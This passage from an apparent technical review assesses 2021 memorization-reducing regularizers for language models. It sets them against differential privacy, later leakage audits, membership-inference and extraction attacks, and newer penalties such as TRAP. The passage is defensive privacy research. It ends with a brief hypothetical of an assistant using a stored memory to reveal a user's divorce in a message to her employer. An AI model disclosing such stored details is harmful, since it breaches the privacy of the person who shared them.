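Part of the difficulty is the size of the model. With 55 million parameters and σ = 1, the noise added at each step is a vector about 7,400 times as long as the clipping threshold, while 100 clipped gradients can add up to at most 100 times the threshold. Averaging over larger batches helps, but if a batch contains a large share of the data, each step uses up more of the privacy budget. More data therefore makes DP cheaper, and Avocado had only 100 users. (The authors don't say which dataset the failed model used.)

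Other results from the time were much better. Inan and colleagues trained a smaller recurrent network on posts by 4.4 million Reddit users, with a DP guarantee that covered everything each user had written. At ε = 6.20 its perplexity was 107.8, compared with 69.4 without DP. Its vocabulary was only 10,000 words, so these numbers aren't directly comparable with 650, but DP clearly raised perplexity by much less. They also fine-tuned a public transformer and reached a perplexity of 81.0 at ε = 1, compared with 49.7 without DP.

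Even earlier, in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017) had trained an LSTM on data from 763,430 users. At ε = 4.6, it predicted the next word correctly 17.5% of the time, the same as without DP, but it needed about 60 times the computation. A company training on millions of people's email would be much closer to these conditions than to a dataset of 100 users, so the perplexity of 650 is weak evidence against DP for the application Mireshghallah et al. had in mind.

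### Do repeated secrets need more noise?

Mireshghallah and colleagues argue that their methods do better on frequently repeated canaries because differential privacy (DP) needs n times the noise to protect a pattern repeated n times. This is true of record-level DP but not of user-level DP.

*Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang et al., 2024) describes the user-level version, in which each step averages the gradients from a user's sampled texts and then clips that average. Fifty copies of a secret therefore can't change the model more in one step than a single copy could, and the noise is large enough to hide the largest change that clipping allows.

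Although the authors call their DP user-level, other details suggest they used record-level DP. They cite Abadi and colleagues for the training method, and they blame its slowness on "per-sample gradient computation". Their micro-batches would provide user-level protection if each contained one user's texts, but the authors don't say that each did. Grouping texts at random wouldn't be enough, because the groups change from one pass to the next, as *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) points out.

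The experiment gave each user up to 50 copies of a secret. If the DP was record-level, the regularizers were compared with a method that was never meant to protect all those copies together. If it was user-level, the noise was still far too small to hide even one user's contribution, which is enough to explain why repeated secrets leaked. Either way, the result does not show that user-level DP with a proper guarantee fails on repeated secrets.

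Inan and colleagues provide direct evidence that user-level DP can reduce how much of individual users' text a model reproduces. Their undefended Reddit model reproduced 3,757 sequences that each came from a single user. Most of the long ones came from automated accounts that had posted the same sentence many times, in one case more than 34,000 times. With user-level DP at ε = 6.20, the model reproduced only 11 single-user sequences, and none of the heavily repeated ones.

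### Canaries with one author

The authors gave every canary to a single user, to imitate a secret that one person repeats in several emails. This is close to the best case for their regularizers, because five random words clearly identify a user if nobody else wrote them. If each canary was a separate text, as the count of 19,500 suggests, the regularizers also act on the hidden state immediately after the secret. An account number in the middle of a long email or a secret that many employees share would be a harder test.

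DP also has difficulty protecting shared secrets. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* points out that a user-level guarantee of ε weakens to kε for a secret that k people have written down.

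## How do the paper's claims look after later work on private training and leakage audits?

Mireshghallah and colleagues stopped pursuing differential privacy with a meaningful guarantee after their attempt at an ε of about 7 produced a model with a perplexity of 650. By 2022, a group that included co-author Huseyin Inan had trained a usable text predictor at nearly the same ε.

### DP with a real guarantee

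In *Planting and Mitigating Memorized Content in Predictive-Text Language Models*, Downey, Dai and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned DistilGPT2, a small transformer pretrained on public English text. The fine-tuning data was Reddit posts plus 50 planted sentences that would be embarrassing or harmful if they leaked. An automatic filter for names and numbers would miss most of these sentences. One was "I wouldn't have won the run-off in 2017 without my corporate connections". The attacker types everything except the last two words and succeeds if the model predicts them.

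When each of the 50 sentences appeared in 256 training examples, the model trained without DP completed all of them. The model trained with DP at ε = 8 completed none, even when the researchers counted its four best guesses. With DP, test loss rose from 3.50 to 3.78, and perplexity from about 33 to about 44.

The experiment shows that a model with public pretraining can keep most of its usefulness at an ε close to the one that ruined the LSTM. Its perplexities aren't comparable with the 650 from 2021, because the LSTM predicted whole words and DistilGPT2 predicts fragments of words. DistilGPT2 had also learned English from public text before training on private text, whereas the LSTM had to learn everything from noisy gradients.

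The result also bears on repeated secrets. If Downey and colleagues used record-level DP, as their citation of Abadi and colleagues suggests, a guarantee of ε = 8 for one example weakens to ε = 2,048 for a sentence that appears in 256 examples. Yet none of these sentences was extracted, so the bound was a poor guide to what an attacker could recover.

The same study tested several heuristic defences, most of which worked poorly. Scrubbing names, dates and numbers from the training text protected 2 of the 50 sentences. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, had little effect. L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameters, reduced memorization in an LSTM, but only at 10 to 20 times the strength that was best for prediction, and it did nothing for DistilGPT2. Downey and colleagues suggest that heuristic defences may assume too much about what sensitive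 text looks like. The 2021 regularizers rely on such an assumption, that sensitive text is text that identifies its author, but the study did not test them.

Microsoft's account of its practice doesn't mention the regularizers either. Victor Rühle and Robert Sim, two more of the 2021 co-authors, helped write the company's November 2021 blog post *Privacy Preserving Machine Learning*. It describes a text predictor for messages and documents that Microsoft trained with careful data sampling, scrubbing of personal information, and DP. Company policy capped ε at 4 over six months for each party whose data went into a model. The omission is weak evidence about how well the regularizers work, because a blog post isn't a full list of methods and a provable bound is easier to defend to customers and regulators than a regularizer is. But the cap shows that Microsoft thought DP was practical for this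 application, with a stricter budget than the one at which the 2021 model failed.

Fine-tuning with DP protects only the fine-tuning data. *VaultGemma* (2025) warns that calling such a model private can be misleading, because the pretraining data remain at risk. Google's VaultGemma team instead trained a 1-billion-parameter model with DP from the start, using the same data mixture as the Gemma 2 models. The team concedes that private models still lag behind non-private ones.

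*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) illustrates the gap with FactScore, the percentage of factual claims in a model's answers that are correct. On AI topics, VaultGemma averaged 43.2%, compared with 51.9% for a Gemma 3 model of similar size and 27.7% for the 2019 model GPT-2. On science topics, VaultGemma scored 39.5%, barely above GPT-2's 39.1%, while Gemma 3 scored 50.4%. Newer data and methods, rather than DP, may explain some of the difference between VaultGemma and Gemma 3.

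The complaints about computation and tuning have held up better. Downey and colleagues had to halve the maximum length of their training texts, from 256 tokens to 128, to keep DP's computational demands manageable. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) reports that DP often required larger batches, higher learning rates and longer training. There has been some progress on choosing settings. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) worked out formulas that predict how computation, privacy and accuracy trade off, so that developers need fewer computationally heavy trial runs.

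### Stricter tests of leakage

Researchers have also become more demanding about defences without a privacy guarantee. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, re-tested five such defences on image classifiers and found that earlier evaluations had underestimated leakage by an order of magnitude. They blame three pitfalls: averaging an attack's success over a whole dataset, using weak attacks or attacks that ignore how the defence works, and comparing the defence with a poor DP baseline.

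To show what averaging hides, they trained 20,000 classifiers, each on a random half of the CIFAR-10 photographs. For every photograph, they compared the classifiers trained on it with those that weren't. They set the membership inference attack to mislabel only 0.1% of non-members as members. Across the dataset, the attack identified 4% of the members. At the same false-positive rate, it succeeded 99.9% of the time on the most exposed photograph.

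Their extreme example is a "defence" that reveals whether one particular person's record was in the training data. It gives that person no privacy, but it would look better on a dataset-wide test as the dataset grew.

Training 20,000 models for every evaluation is impractical, so Aerni and colleagues recommend planting canaries that resemble the most exposed records and attacking only those. Using 500 deliberately mislabelled photographs as canaries and 64 models, they came close to the result for the most exposed photograph.

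Aerni and colleagues do not assess the 2021 regularizers, so the following comparison applies their protocol but is not one of their findings. Mireshghallah and colleagues planted canaries made of random words, which are unusual enough to be a sensible choice for an LSTM. But they averaged exposure over users. If 99 users' canaries had an exposure of 20 bits and one user's had 76, the average would be 20.6, even though an attacker would guess that user's secret first.

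Canaries also have to suit the defence being tested. One of the five defences, SELENA, trains several models on overlapping parts of the data. It then trains a final model on their predictions, using for each example only the models that were not trained on it. The attack identified 13.8% of mislabelled canaries, but 52.7% when the researchers also gave each canary a near-duplicate, because a model trained without one copy had often been trained on the other. The 2021 regularizers have a similar weakness when several users share a secret, which the paper's canaries could not detect because each had a single author.

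Mireshghallah and colleagues also did not run an adaptive attack, one designed around the defence, so their 2021 results only cover an attacker who knows nothing about the regularizers. Aerni and colleagues ran such an attack on HAMP, a defence that scrambles a classifier's confidence scores. A standard attack found only 2.1% of members, but one that ignored the scores and used only the predicted labels found almost three times as many. Someone who knew how the regularizers worked could train a new discriminator on the hidden states or concentrate on secrets in the middle of long emails, though these attacks might fail.

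The DP baseline has held up better. Aerni and colleagues argue that a heuristic defence should be compared with DP-SGD at similar accuracy, even if reaching that accuracy requires so little noise that the guarantee becomes meaningless. Mireshghallah and colleagues made this kind of comparison. But Aerni and colleagues also used newer training techniques and searched for the DP settings that gave the most privacy at a given accuracy, and the 2021 paper reports no such search.

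A better-tuned DP model might have beaten the regularizers in 2021. Aerni and colleagues' more accurate DP classifier had an ε above 10⁸, yet it resisted the attack far better than any heuristic defence with similar accuracy. The attack's detection rates against those defences were at least 5.5 times as high. However, these experiments used only photographs and tested only membership inference, which the regularizers don't target, so the result may not carry over.

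Work from 2026 gives auditors of language models two reasons to avoid canaries like those in the 2021 experiments. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) points out that a model fine-tuned with LoRA, a common method that trains only a small number of added parameters, may be unable to learn text that is too unlike the rest of its training data. Canaries made of random words could then make a leaky model look safe. Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026) explain in *Detectability without Interference* that canaries in the same training run can also interfere with one another, which makes each one harder to detect. The Avocado experiments put 1,400 different canaries into one dataset, so they may have understated leakage for every method.

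*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) uses a more realistic design. Its 800 canaries are email addresses and phone numbers in ordinary sentences, divided among six levels of repetition. Another 1,000, made the same way, are kept out of the training data to measure how well a model does on private details it never saw. The 2021 paper had no such check for its "real canaries."

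The tab attack, which counts only exact completions, now looks weak as well. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, cite research in which random sampling nearly doubled the risk of leakage compared with always taking the top prediction. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) shows that models can also reproduce memorized text with small changes, which an exact match would miss. (The same objection applies to the zero that Downey and colleagues report for DP.)

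An attacker can use a fine-tuned model's wrong predictions to identify its training texts. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) presents an attack that checks, wherever the model's top prediction is wrong, whether the model gives the correct word a higher probability than the pretrained model did. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified 14.0% of training texts, compared with 1.8% for earlier methods. It requires no extra training and only two passes over each text.

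### Newer training penalties

The idea of reducing memorization with an extra loss term is still alive, and in one recent study it did much better than DP. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, divide the training data at random into two halves and train a reference model on one of them. They then train the model they intend to release on the other half. For each token x, the loss is

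−log p(x) + w · max(0, log p(x) − log p_ref(x) − τ)

Here p(x) is the probability that the new model gives the token, p_ref(x) is the reference model's probability, w is the weight of the penalty, and τ is a threshold that is normally zero. If both models give "attached" a probability of 0.9 after "please find the report", the penalty is zero, because the reference model learned the phrase from the other half of the data. But if the new model gives the next digit of Alice's account number a probability of 0.9 and the reference model gives it 0.1, the difference in log-probability is log 9, or about 2.2. With w = 1, the gradient of the penalty cancels the ordinary gradient for that digit, so the model stops learning it. A larger w pushes the probability back down.

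Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested this on student essays containing real personal details, synthetic job applications, and clinical cases with made-up patient identifiers. They scored each model by whichever of four measures best distinguished training secrets from unseen ones. TRAP removed most of the memorization with little loss in prediction quality. Most of the dozen or so other regularizers they tried hardly reduced it. DP reduced memorization to the level of an untrained model only when it also erased most of the model's gains from fine-tuning.

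In one test, the researchers mixed 20 secret numbers into 2,000 job applications. The undefended model memorized the numbers almost perfectly, and TRAP nearly eliminated the memorization while raising the loss by a few thousandths. At privacy budgets strict enough to have a similar effect, DP raised the loss to several times that of the undefended model. Downey and colleagues got a much better result for DP, but the two results are compatible because they had millions of Reddit posts, and 2,000 examples is very few for DP.

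TRAP has some of the same weaknesses as the 2021 method. It offers no privacy guarantee, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say they did not test an attacker who adapts to it. Their scores also average over all the secrets in a test, a practice that Aerni and colleagues criticize. The released model is trained on only half the data, though in these tests it did better than competitors that used all of it.

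TRAP's penalty acts on the probability of every token, while the 2021 terms act on a single hidden state, so TRAP covers a secret in the middle of an email. It also gives the model no incentive to suppress a writer's frequent use of semicolons if people in the other half of the data use them often too.

Shared secrets remain a problem, however. If 100 employees have all typed the company's credit card number, a random split will almost certainly put copies in both halves. The reference model can then learn the number too, and the penalty disappears. To confine a secret that only Alice repeats to one half, the split would have to keep all of her emails together.

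Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, penalize short word sequences that the fine-tuned model predicts much more confidently than the original pretrained model does. They tested this on models with up to 70 billion parameters. Given the start of a passage, the largest model reproduced the next 20 tokens exactly for 25.7% of its training samples without the penalty and 7.4% with it. Task performance fell by about five points. These figures count only exact matches, so they probably understate the remaining memorization.

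Szep and colleagues got worse results with a regularizer meant to discourage models from learning names. They fine-tuned models on German hospital discharge summaries, then prompted the models with the text before a patient's or doctor's name and the name's first letter. A model with 1 billion parameters produced the right name 91 times after ordinary fine-tuning and 6,841 times with the regularizer. The researchers attribute the increase to a conflict between the two training objectives. On synthetic financial documents, the same regularizer reduced leakage slightly.

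DP did well in this comparison at 1 billion parameters but not at 8 billion. With the same prompts, the larger model produced names from anywhere in the dataset 7,564 times without a defence and 6,594 times with DP at ε = 6. It did so only 43 times after preference training, in which the model learns to favour text with the names masked. Unlike DP, preference training requires someone to label the names first. Szep and colleagues could not try user-level DP because they had no way to group the records by patient.

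None of these comparisons includes the discriminator or the distance penalty. TRAP shows that a penalty can beat DP when there is little data, but its success can't be credited to those two terms, because they act on a different part of the model.

### Privacy beyond training data

Mireshghallah's later work treats memorization as a smaller part of the privacy problem, as the title of *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) indicates. *What Does It Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022), which she co-wrote, concluded that developers should train language models on text that people produced for public use. By that standard, a company shouldn't train a predictor on its employees' private email at all, whatever privacy term it adds to the loss.

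Two benchmarks that she co-wrote, *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (2024) and *CIMemories* (2026), test for contextual integrity, the idea that privacy depends on whether information flows in a way that suits the setting where someone shared it. *CIMemories* applies this to the persistent memory of AI assistants. For example, an assistant with a stored note about Alice's divorce might mention it in a message it helps her write to her employer. Neither of the 2021 regularizers could have prevented this, because the information came from the assistant's notes and not from its training data.
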